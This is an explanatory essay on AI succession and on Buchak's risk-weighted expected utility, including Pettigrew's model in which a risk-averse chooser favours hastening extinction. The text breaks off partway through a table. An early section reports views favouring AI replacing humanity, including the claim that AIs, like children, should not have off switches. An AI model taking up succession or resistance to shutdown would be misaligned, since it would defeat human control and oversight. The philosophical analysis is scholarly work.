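# Risk-weighted expected utility and AI succession when both human-led and AI-led futures could go terribly wrong

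## What are AI succession, suffering risks and risk-weighted expected utility?

AI succession means AI systems replacing humans as the beings that determine the long-run future, whether or not any humans survive. It could happen by force, by agreement, or gradually, as people hand over decisions until AI systems make all the ones that matter. The alternative is that humans stay in control. Anyone choosing between the two must do so while very uncertain, because nobody knows how well either future would go.

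Roughly four kinds of future are possible. In a flourishing future, vast numbers of beings live extremely well for a very long time. A modest future contains some value but far less than it could have had, for instance because a comfortable civilisation does little with its opportunities. An empty future contains nobody whose life goes well or badly. Extinction would lead to this, as would succession by machines that build, trade and spread through space but feel nothing. In a suffering-filled future, misery dominates on such a scale and for so long that the total value is far below zero, meaning it would have been better if nobody had existed.

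A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of events that cause suffering, human or not, on a cosmically significant scale. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines an example that doesn't require AI, in which humanity survives for a billion years with about ten billion people alive at any time, nearly all of them in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them.

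Keeping control and handing it over to AI are gambles on much the same outcomes, with different probabilities. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), a rule for choosing between gambles developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lets a cautious chooser give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. REU seems to support the case for going slowly with succession, but how far it does so depends on the details of the rule and on how bad the worst outcomes are on each side.

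### Who favours succession and who opposes it

The idea of AI succession is older than today's AI companies. In 1987, the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec wrote about machines that would surpass everything people know and that people could proudly regard as their descendants, according to *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026).

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes meeting people who hold this view at an invite-only symposium in New York in September 2025. The symposium was about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, an AI market researcher named Dan Faggella, argued that the capacity for experience may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is only its present carrier. On this view, if AI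 could carry it much further and feel kinds of bliss that nobody can now imagine, people should let it. The argument assumes that the successors would feel something, because otherwise the handover would produce a future without experience. A researcher from a major AI company was relaxed about human extinction for another reason, telling Samuel that the human spirit will live on in AIs because they were trained on human text. That is a weak reason, because it would seem to apply even to a machine with no experiences at all.

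People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of that, since Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, also attended and told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool. Faggella answered that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with Carson.

Some individual supporters are influential, though. Samuel recounts that in 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in an argument over whether digital minds should take over. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, compares AIs to children, whom no parent would want to fit with an off switch. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an essay in which Sutton, asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, replied that he saw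 nothing sacred in human DNA.

A milder position is probably more common. People who hold it don't want humans to disappear, but they expect or accept that AI will end up ruling them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI circles see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. One person building AI at a large lab told Teslo that he didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everybody dying. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) calls the belief that humanity should hand over control to AI "handoverism", and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so the figure is best taken as an impression. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea.

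People can accept AI succession without wanting it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He says people agree that this is inevitable without agreeing that it is good, and he wants them to reject the consensus. If succession were inevitable, there would be little left to decide, because a decision rule needs at least two options that people can actually take.

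The heads of the leading companies say publicly that humans should stay in charge. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender humanity's control over its future. They propose that AI labs agree on limits to how capable such systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit should be or who would check that labs comply.

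Anthropic's position on AI succession is in dispute. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him and wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. Castro (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios, which had published the report, stood by it. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a handover. Amodei distinguishes letting an AI govern society from letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and only the first would be succession.

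Replacement by posthumans is a borderline case between human-led and AI-led futures. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to replace the human species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves, merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Whether a civilisation of uploaded minds counts as human-led depends partly on how the term is defined, but its inhabitants could flourish or suffer either way.

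### Expected utility

These disputes are mostly about what is likely and what is valuable. A separate question is how to combine probabilities and values to make a choice. The usual way is to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns choosing means to one's ends. "Utility" is the number that measures an outcome's value. It could stand for one person's pleasure or for the goodness of the whole world.

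If an option has three possible outcomes, worth 0, 10 and 50, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, its expected utility is (0.2 × 0) + (0.5 × 10) + (0.3 × 50) = 20. Someone who follows expected utility theory would be indifferent between this option and a guaranteed outcome worth 20.

Pettigrew gives an example in which always maximizing expected utility seems too rigid a rule. Sheila is a birdwatcher who cares only about pleasure, and each new species she sees adds as much pleasure as the last. For a birthday trip, she can go to Shapwick Heath, where she is sure to see 49 new species, or to Leighton Moss, where she will see 100 if the migration has not started and none if it has. She thinks the two are equally likely. Leighton Moss has an expected utility of 50, against 49 for Shapwick Heath, so under this rule she has to gamble. Yet choosing the 49 species doesn't seem foolish, because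 one extra species on average is a small gain for accepting an even chance of seeing none.

### How the risk-weighted rule works

Buchak's rule builds on another way of calculating expected utility. This method ranks the outcomes from worst to best and starts with the value of the worst, since the chooser is certain to get at least that. For each better outcome, it adds the improvement over the outcome just below, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. In the three-outcome example, the chooser has a probability of 0.8 of gaining at least the first 10, and of 0.3 of gaining a further 40. The total is 0 + (0.8 × 10) + (0.3 × 40) = 20, the same expected utility as before.

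REU changes one thing in this calculation. Before multiplying, the chooser passes each probability through a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing at least this well into a decision weight. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ in ascending order, with values u₁ to uₙ:

REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least xₖ)) × (uₖ − uₖ₋₁), summing from k = 2 to k = n

The function must rise from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, so that impossible improvements count for nothing and certain ones count in full. A common illustration is r(x) = x², which gives every uncertain improvement less weight than its probability, and much less if the improvement is unlikely. The table applies this function to the example.

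| Step | Size of step | Probability of doing at least this well | Contribution to expected utility | Weight under r(x) = x² | Contribution to REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the worst outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| From 0 up to 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| From 10 up to 50 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 10 |

The option is now worth only 10. This value is a weighted sum of the outcomes, and the weights differ from the probabilities. The worst outcome has a probability of 0.2 but a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The middle one gets 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, a little above its probability of 0.5, and the best gets 0.09 instead of 0.3. The weights still add up to 1. Caution has moved weight from the best outcome to the other two without changing anyone's beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

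The shape of r represents the chooser's attitude to risk. A straight line, r(x) = x, gives expected utility. A convex function, which curves upwards like x², makes the chooser risk-avoidant. A concave function, such as the square root, gives extra weight to the better outcomes and makes the chooser risk-inclined. The most cautious function stays at zero until the probability reaches 1, so that only the worst outcome counts. Pettigrew excludes this function by requiring r to be strictly increasing, while Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, allows it by requiring only that r never decreases.

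For Sheila, Shapwick Heath is worth 49 whatever her risk function, since a certain outcome leaves nothing to discount. Leighton Moss is worth 100 × r(½). With r(x) = x², that is 25, so she should choose Shapwick Heath. She would make the same choice with far less caution. Pettigrew notes that among functions of the form r(x) = xᵏ, any k above about 1.03 is enough.

It is hard to tell from an exponent how cautious somebody is, so here is the guaranteed number of birds that would be exactly as good as various chances of seeing 100, with none otherwise:

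| Chance of 100 species | Expected utility | r(x) = x¹·⁵ | r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 71.6 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 35.4 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |

Pettigrew calls the 1.5 level moderate, which seems fair for the even chance but more debatable for the 10 per cent chance. With r(x) = x², the worse half of the possibilities gets three times the weight of the better half. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks a ratio of five to one is close to the limit but still not unreasonable. So the squared function involves much more caution than Sheila needs, but Buchak would still allow it.

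### The Allais choices

One could reply that Sheila is simply making a mistake, and a small one, since she gives up a single expected bird. The economist Maurice Allais produced a harder case in 1953. It involves a lottery with 100 tickets and two separate choices, between A and B and between C and D. Mogensen sets out the prizes like this:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
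| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A and C to D. Taking the certain million seems sensible, and so does trying for five million when the most likely result is nothing either way. But no assignment of values to the prizes makes both preferences fit expected utility. Within each pair, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so they don't affect which gamble has the higher expected utility. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore also prefer D to C.

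The cancelling ignores how the tickets combine. B guarantees a million dollars, so swapping it for A introduces the possibility of getting nothing. Swapping D for C doesn't, because D could already pay nothing. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory does not let people care about "global" properties of a gamble, such as its minimum. REU does. Suppose that nothing is worth 0, a million dollars 1 and five million 2, and that r(x) = x². Then B is worth 1 and A is worth 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901, so REU ranks B above A. C is worth 0.02 and D only 0.0121, so REU ranks C above D.

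That result also depends on the values. If five million dollars were worth five times as much as one million, A would have a value of 1.0201 and the same chooser would prefer it to the certain million. Buchak's rule allows the common choices, but only for some combinations of convex risk function and values.

Briggs, reviewing Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, lists three possible responses to the puzzle: give up expected utility, as Buchak does; call the common preferences irrational; or redescribe the outcomes. For example, one could say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. Then the prizes on ticket 100 are no longer the same in A and C, and the conflict with expected utility goes away. This redescription is plausible for some people, but less plausible for someone who sincerely says they would feel no regret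 and still wants the guarantee. Whether REU does better is also disputed. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that it can handle the Allais choices once the gambles include everything that matters to the chooser.

### Weighting by rank is different from diminishing value

An older explanation of caution is compatible with expected utility. A second million dollars usually does less for a person than the first, which economists call diminishing marginal value. Someone who values money this way will turn down many even bets with money while still maximising expected utility. Diminishing marginal value changes the values that go into the expected utility sum, while a risk function changes their weights.

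Sheila could be cautious in either way. Suppose that her pleasure grew only with the square root of the number of species she saw. Then 49 species would be worth 7 and 100 would be worth 10, and the gamble would have an expected utility of 5. She would choose Shapwick Heath even without Buchak's theory. Pettigrew rules out this explanation by stipulating that the hundredth species pleases her as much as the first, so if she is still right to take the 49, the reason must be something other than how much she values each species.

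Diminishing value and rank-based weighting can differ in practice as well. The value of an outcome stays the same whatever else might have happened, but its rank-based weight depends on how it compares with the option's other possible outcomes. With r(x) = x², an outcome that has a probability of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.36 if it is the worst thing an option could lead to, and only 0.04 if it is the best. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, also cites a theorem of Matthew Rabin's as strong evidence that diminishing value cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Roughly, a person who refused slightly favourable small bets at every level of wealth, purely because money mattered less to them the more they had, would also have to refuse large bets with enormous prizes.

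The difference matters a lot for the long-run future. One person might think that a galaxy full of happy lives is only slightly better than a planet full of them. This is a view about value, and it makes the flourishing future closer in value to the modest one. Another person might think that every happy life counts equally, so the galaxy is vastly better, and still refuse to gamble on it. Representing this second person's preferences requires something like a risk function. Someone can also be averse to risk and think that additional happy lives add less and less value. But believing this about good lives does not settle how the badness of bad lives adds up, which we would need to know before saying anything about a future filled with suffering.

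### What the numbers have to get right

Putting numbers on whole futures involves choices about scale. Two of them, the zero point and the unit, do not affect how REU ranks the options. In the formula, values appear only as the worst value, u₁, and as differences between neighbouring values. Adding the same constant to every outcome of every option therefore raises each REU by that constant, and multiplying all the values by the same positive number multiplies each REU by that number. Subtracting 20 from each outcome in the three-outcome example changes the values to −20, −10 and 30 and lowers the REU from 10 to −10. The same subtraction would lower a rival option's REU from 12 to −8, so the rival would still rank higher.

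Zero therefore has no special role in the rule. Assigning 0 to the empty future is convenient, but a suffering-filled future gets extra weight because it ranks last, not because its value is negative. The chooser does have to estimate relative distances, such as how far the suffering-filled future lies below the empty one compared with how far the flourishing future lies above it. Unlike rescaling, taking the square root of every value would change those relative distances and could reverse a choice.

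The probabilities of the best and worst outcomes matter just as much. An option's suffering tail is the small probability that it leads to a suffering-filled future. If that tail is 1 per cent and the chooser uses r(x) = x², it gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, nearly double its probability. A 1 per cent chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of its probability. At one in a million, the worst outcome's weight is still about double its probability, while the best outcome's weight is one in a trillion. The overall effect therefore comes mostly from shrinking the weight of unlikely good outcomes, and much less from doubling the weight of unlikely bad ones. From this asymmetry, Pettigrew concludes that a moderately risk-avoidant person who cares about the total value of the future might do best to hasten human extinction.

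## How can extra weight on the worst outcomes favour hastening extinction?

Pettigrew's argument targets longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and making that future better. Longtermists usually defend this view with expected utility. They argue that the future could be so large and so good that even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction is worth more than anything else the same money could buy. Pettigrew accepts their account of value and their optimism about the future, and changes only the decision rule. The argument appeared as a working paper in 2022 and in *The Monist* in 2024.

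### Four futures and three uses for the money

In the model, a philanthropist has a large sum of money and three options. She can give it to the Happy Future Fund, an imaginary charity that would lower the probability of extinction in the coming century by 1 in 100,000. She can give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity and would raise that probability by the same amount. Or she can keep the money and leave the probability unchanged.

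The value of a future is the total human pleasure it contains minus the total human pain. One unit of value is a year of one person's life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

| Future | Pettigrew's description | Value | Probability if she keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing ("long happy") | Ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all extremely happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
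| Modest ("middling") | A long mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10¹¹ | All the rest, about 99% |
| Near-term extinction | Humanity ends within a century, after mediocre lives | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Suffering-filled ("long miserable") | Ten billion people at a time for a billion years, nearly all in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The value of the flourishing future is ten billion people multiplied by a billion years. The suffering-filled future has the negative of that value, because Pettigrew assumes that pain can be as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. The modest future is worth as much as a decade of extraordinary happiness for ten billion people. Near-term extinction has a small positive value, since people live for up to a century before it happens.

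The flourishing future is a hundred times as likely as the suffering-filled one. This is a concession to longtermists, who expect the long rise in human welfare to continue. When the philanthropist changes the probability of extinction, the other three probabilities all change by the same factor.

Expected utility clearly favours lowering the extinction risk, because the flourishing future adds 10¹⁴ units to the status quo's expected utility and the suffering-filled future subtracts only 10¹². Lowering the risk gains about a billion units, and raising it loses about as many. Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life. On these numbers, the Happy Future Fund would be a better use of the money than saving ten million children.

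### Without the suffering-filled future, caution favours survival

Suppose that the suffering-filled future were impossible and its probability went to the modest future instead. Extinction would then be the worst outcome. With e as the probability of extinction and p as the probability of the flourishing future, the risk-weighted value of an option would be:

REU = u(extinction) + r(1 − e) × [u(modest) − u(extinction)] + r(p) × [u(flourishing) − u(modest)]

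Lowering the extinction risk raises both 1 − e and p. Since Pettigrew requires r to be strictly increasing, both weights go up, and the Happy Future Fund is the better choice whatever the chooser's attitude to risk. The gain is smaller for a risk-averse chooser, who gives little weight to an extra chance of the flourishing future, but it is still a gain because all the probability moves from a worse outcome to better ones.

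A more detailed model gives a similar result. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy applied Buchak's rule to charities that reduce existential risk, help farmed animals or improve global health. The bad states in the model were combinations of hens suffering immensely, shrimp suffering immensely and the value of the future being lost in a catastrophe. The model didn't include risks of future suffering, which Duffy left as a possible extension. For projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years, existential risk reduction stayed at least five times as cost-effective as the next-best option under Buchak's rule. The cost-effectiveness of the riskier kind of project fell below zero when Duffy added a strong aversion to uncertain probabilities, since such a project might backfire. But giving the worst outcomes extra weight did not by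 itself count against survival, because losing the future was one of those outcomes.

### With it, the ranking reverses

Once the suffering-filled future is back in the model, lowering the extinction risk shifts some probability from extinction to a far worse outcome as well as to better ones. The flourishing future gains about one chance in ten billion, and the suffering-filled future about one in a trillion. Under r(x) = x¹·⁵, these changes are enough to reverse Pettigrew's ranking, putting the Quiet End Foundation first, keeping the money second and the Happy Future Fund last.

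He reports the ranking without breaking it down, but we can work out where it comes from using his inputs. This table shows how the value of the gamble changes, in millions of units, when the extinction risk falls by 1 in 100,000.

| Part of the change | Expected utility | REU with r(x) = x¹·⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| More chance of the flourishing future | +1,010.1 | +4.8 |
| More chance of at least the modest future | +1.0 | +1.5 |
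| More chance of the suffering-filled future | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001.0 | −8.9 |

Removing the suffering-filled row from the right-hand column leaves a gain of 6.3 million, so that row alone accounts for the reversal. But the loss from the suffering-filled future is only 50% larger under REU than under expected utility, while the gain from the flourishing future almost disappears.

### Where the switch happens

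The rule determines the size of each effect. Let p be the probability of the flourishing future, s the probability of the suffering tail, and r(x) = xᵏ. The best outcome has weight r(p) = pᵏ. The worst outcome has weight 1 − r(1 − s) = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is about ks when s is small.

At k = 1.5, the flourishing future's weight falls by a factor of about 316, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 32 million, while the suffering-filled future's weight rises from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million.

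The following threshold is calculated from Pettigrew's numbers but does not appear in his paper. Lowering the extinction risk increases p and s by the same small fraction, ε, which is about 1 in 99,000. The flourishing future's weight then rises by kε × pᵏ and the suffering-filled future's by kε × s. The two futures' utilities are equally far from zero and kε cancels, so if we ignore the modest future, lowering the risk is better as long as pᵏ is greater than s. With p = 10⁻⁵ and s = 10⁻⁷, they are equal when 5k = 7, which gives a threshold of k = 1.4. Including the modest future slightly strengthens the case for survival and raises the threshold to about 1.41.

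The weights in the next table are in ten-millionths. The second column gives the guaranteed number of birds that Sheila would consider as good as an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

| k | Certain birds | Weight of flourishing | Weight of suffering-filled | Effect of lowering extinction risk (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 1 | +1,001 |
| 1.2 | 43.5 | 10 | 1.2 | +110 |
| 1.3 | 40.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | +30 |
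| 1.4 | 37.9 | 1 | 1.4 | +1.4 |
| 1.5 | 35.4 | 0.32 | 1.5 | −8.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.001 | 2 | −18.2 |

So a chooser can favour hastening extinction without being unusually risk-averse. Accepting 37 certain birds in place of a gamble that offers 50 on average is risk-averse enough. Somebody who holds out for 41 is also risk-averse, but she should still fund the Happy Future Fund. Any rule that trades one consideration off against another has a tipping point somewhere, so a difference as small as four birds can change what it recommends. The more serious issue is how far this tipping point moves when the inputs change.

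### Pettigrew's own checks

Pettigrew first considers making the flourishing future more valuable. It might contain great art, science and philosophy whose worth goes beyond the pleasure people take in them, while the suffering-filled future contains no corresponding bads. He finds that at k = 1.5 the Quiet End Foundation is still the better choice unless these goods multiply the value of the flourishing future by more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6 it is still better even with a factor of 8. Solving for the break-even points directly gives slightly higher figures, 2.9 and 9. At k = 2 the break-even factor is about 900. Someone just cautious enough to favour extinction could therefore avoid that conclusion by placing a high value on culture, but a more cautious person would need to value it enormously.

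If the existence of intelligent beings were good in itself, apart from what they achieve, it would add value to the suffering-filled future too, and Pettigrew accepts that this could reverse the ranking. He rejects this idea because he thinks we value humanity's existence for what people can do with it, such as loving each other or making things. In the suffering-filled future, they do none of these things. Similarly, people who want humanity to go on presumably want it to go on in a good way, so a billion years of misery would frustrate their wish.

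Counting animals and digital minds doesn't help much either. If including them multiplies every value by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. Pettigrew adds that the historical trend is less encouraging once other species count, because the average welfare of livestock has fallen sharply while their numbers have grown.

Changing the probability of extinction makes no difference to the ranking. One in 100 is a conservative estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 in August 2022. Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation wins at k = 1.5 or above for any starting probability of extinction, and also if the donation changes that probability by as little as 1 in 10 million or as much as 1 in 100. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the switch depends on comparing pᵏ with s, and the probability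 of extinction hardly affects that comparison. A bigger donation increases the gains and losses together.

In his last check, Pettigrew supposes that both charities also spend some of the money on improving the future if there is one. This roughly doubles the probability of the flourishing future and divides the suffering tail by a number n. As n increases, the Happy Future Fund overtakes the Quiet End Foundation almost immediately at k = 1.5, but not until n is nearly 5 at k = 1.7. At k = 2 the Quiet End Foundation is still ahead at n = 9. Pettigrew takes this to show that the ranking can become very sensitive to the degree of risk aversion, and that a very cautious person would need a dramatic improvement in the future's prospects before wanting to prolong it. However, the ranking at k = 2 reverses at about n = 9.8, soon after the last value he checks. More caution barely raises that threshold,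 which is about 10.3 at k = 3.

### Inputs that can undo the argument

The modest future explains that limit. It is almost certain if humanity survives, so a risk function hardly discounts it. It adds about 10¹¹ units to the value of surviving, while the suffering-filled future subtracts about 10¹². Dividing the suffering tail by ten makes the two about equal, and the tiny weight of the flourishing future then no longer matters.

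Mogensen describes Pettigrew's probabilities as apparently reasonable for a simplified model, but 1 in 10 million is arguably too high for a future in which nearly everyone is in unremitting pain for a billion years. People in such a world might be able to end their lives. Rulers powerful enough to prevent them could presumably keep them contented instead, and it is hard to see why they wouldn't. These points aren't decisive, because people often go on living through terrible circumstances, out of hope, attachment to others or instinct, and rulers who could make their subjects happy might not care to. But nobody has good evidence for the figure, and small changes to it have large effects. At 1 in 100 million, the switch to favouring extinction moves from k = 1.41 to about 1.94. At 1 in a billion, k would have to exceed 200, which would mean ignoring practically everything except the worst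 case.

More caution can't always offset a smaller tail here, because survival also brings a near-certain benefit that caution doesn't remove. It always could if flourishing and misery were the only long futures.

The value of the modest future is therefore an important assumption, and Pettigrew does not vary it on its own. He sets it at 10¹¹. Spread over a billion years and ten billion people, this makes each year of life a hundred-millionth as good as a year in the flourishing future. If humanity instead lasted only a thousand years, with ten billion people whose lives were a tenth as good as the best, that future would be worth 10¹² units. A chooser with k = 1.5 would then prefer to lower the extinction risk, even if the value of the century before extinction were raised to match. With ten thousand years of such lives, a chooser with k = 2 would prefer this too.

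A defender of the model could say, perhaps rightly, that the modest future is a mixture that includes many miserable lives, so good and bad might nearly cancel. But if they nearly cancel on average, some of the futures in the mixture are probably worse than nothing, and lumping them together hides this. In a better model that separated them, the chance of ending up below zero might be far greater than 1 in 10 million, though most of the futures below zero would be much less bad than the worst one. This could restore the case for extinction or weaken it further, and we can't tell which from the four-future model.

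Whether REU favours hastening extinction depends on how likely flourishing and misery each are, as well as on the odds between them. Longtermists therefore can't rule out hastening extinction just by showing that flourishing is far more likely than misery. The next table keeps the odds of flourishing to misery at 100 to 1 and changes only how likely both are.

| Flourishing future | Suffering-filled future | Exponent above which raising extinction risk wins |
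|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 | 7.7 |

Buchak's rough limit of five to one corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. Someone who thinks that flourishing has at least a 1 in 10 chance can therefore be as cautious as Buchak allows and still want humanity to survive, even though the suffering tail in that row is ten thousand times larger than Pettigrew's. The argument works best against people who think a wonderful future is unlikely but want to bet on it anyway, as some but not all longtermists do.

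An earlier sketch of the argument, in Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021), does not specify this probability. It has three possible outcomes: painless extinction within a generation, a trillion happy lives, or a trillion miserable ones. A £100 donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the happy lives by 0.0002 percentage points and the chance of the miserable ones by 0.0001. The same donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers both chances by 0.0001 percentage points. According to the sketch, even a slightly risk-averse donor should choose the Quiet End Foundation. Whether that is right depends on how likely the happy lives were before the donation. A donor with r(x) = x¹·⁵ would choose the Happy Future Fund if that chance was 50 per cent, but the Quiet End Foundation if it was 1 per cent.

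### Is this just diminishing value?

A critic could accept all the numbers but deny that attitudes to risk explain why someone isn't moved by a small chance of 10¹⁹ happy years. That person may instead doubt that 10¹⁹ happy years are a hundred million times as good as 10¹¹.

Expected utility also favours raising the extinction risk once the value of the flourishing future falls by a factor of about 110, provided that the suffering-filled future stays as bad as before. Diminishing value can therefore produce the same recommendation without Buchak's theory, but only if it applies to happiness and not to misery. If the value of the flourishing future and the badness of the suffering-filled one shrink by the same factor, the flourishing future still counts for a hundred times as much in expectation, and expected utility still favours survival.

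Some people think that suffering adds up in a way that happiness doesn't, and they can reach Pettigrew's conclusion from that premise. Pettigrew doesn't rely on it, because his longtermist counts every happy year equally. Objecting that she doesn't really count them equally changes his case instead of answering it, and it leaves the Allais choices unexplained.

A blunter objection is that most people would surely think it mad to ask whether we should end the world to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of a terrible future, when a wonderful one was a hundred times as likely. Buchak's theory gets much of its support from ordinary judgements about risk, like Sheila's about birds, so its defenders can't easily dismiss ordinary judgements about extinction. This is a real problem for the theory, but expected utility has a similar one. Given the same inputs, it recommends letting ten million children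 die to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which few people would do. Perhaps both results cast more doubt on adding up happiness over a billion years than on either decision rule.

### Four fixed values may be too few

The model also includes no values beyond ±10¹⁹. If people or their successors spread beyond Earth, the future could contain far more happiness or misery than that. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a spread of possible values so wide that the future has no well-defined expected value.

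As a simplified example, suppose that a future ten times as good is a tenth as likely, and that the same holds for bad futures, without end. Each tenfold step then contributes the same amount to expected utility, so the good and bad totals both grow without limit and the difference between them is undefined. For a cautious chooser with r(x) = x¹·⁵, each step on the good side contributes only about a third as much as the one before, so the good total is finite. Each step on the bad side still counts for about one and a half times its expected value, so the bad total grows without limit and the risk-weighted value of survival would be infinitely negative.

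In such a case, the rule would rank certain extinction above any future with these tails, however unlikely the tails were. It also could not rank two ways of surviving, since both would be infinitely bad. This could be read as an argument for extinction, or equally as a sign that the rule needs bounded values or some other restriction. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) considers switching to a risk-sensitive rule to deal with these distributions but does not endorse it.

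### What Pettigrew concludes

Pettigrew lays out the argument so that readers can see which assumption they would have to give up to reject its conclusion. It assumes that the morally right choice is the one the correct decision theory recommends, given the chooser's probabilities and attitude to risk, as long as these are reasonable, and the values set by morality. It also assumes that the correct theory is Buchak's. If, in our actual situation, those inputs favour the Quiet End Foundation for anyone moderately risk-averse, such a person should donate there. Only this last step depends on the four futures and their numbers. Pettigrew also defends a stronger conclusion, that even people who don't mind risk should donate there, which requires a further principle about whose attitude to risk should count.

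Pettigrew does not recommend hastening extinction. In the abstract of the published version, he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism. He expects many readers to take the conclusion as proof of a flaw in the longtermist's account of value or in judging actions purely by their results, but he is agnostic about whether they are right. In the working paper, he says he doesn't know what the overall conclusion should be, and that he hopes to change how people think about risk in moral decisions, not where they send their money.

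Even someone who accepted every premise of the argument would have reason to hesitate before acting on its conclusion. In the model, the Quiet End Foundation makes extinction more likely and misery less likely, painlessly and with known probabilities. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that anything people could actually do to hasten extinction would have that effect.

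## Where do empty, modest and suffering-filled futures rank?

Under Buchak's rule, an outcome's weight depends on which outcomes are worse and which are better, so the chooser must rank them first. Pettigrew ranked futures by subtracting human pain from human pleasure. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, offers many other rankings, and philosophers disagree a great deal about where an empty future belongs. Two people with the same probabilities and risk function can therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI succession without either being mistaken about risk.

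### How the weight of an empty future changes

Suppose an option has a 20 per cent chance of leading to an empty future, and the chooser uses r(x) = x². The weight the chooser gives the empty future depends on the probability of a worse one.

| What ranks below emptiness | Calculation | Weight of emptiness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1² − 0.8² | 0.36 |
| A 5% suffering tail | 0.95² − 0.75² | 0.34 |
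| A 20% suffering tail | 0.8² − 0.6² | 0.28 |

If emptiness has probability q and something worse has probability t, emptiness gets a weight of q × (2 − 2t − q). This is more than its probability as long as t is below (1 − q)/2, which is 40 per cent in this example. A small probability of suffering therefore barely reduces the weight of emptiness, but it adds a worse outcome to be cautious about.

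The weight on emptiness falls much further if modest futures, as well as suffering-filled ones, rank below it. If the option has a 40 per cent chance of a modest future as well as the 20 per cent chance of a suffering-filled one, that weight is only 0.12.

### Total welfare and critical levels

Moral views are easier to compare when the contents of each future stay fixed. In the next table, the modest future has an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

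| View | What makes a future better | Order from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
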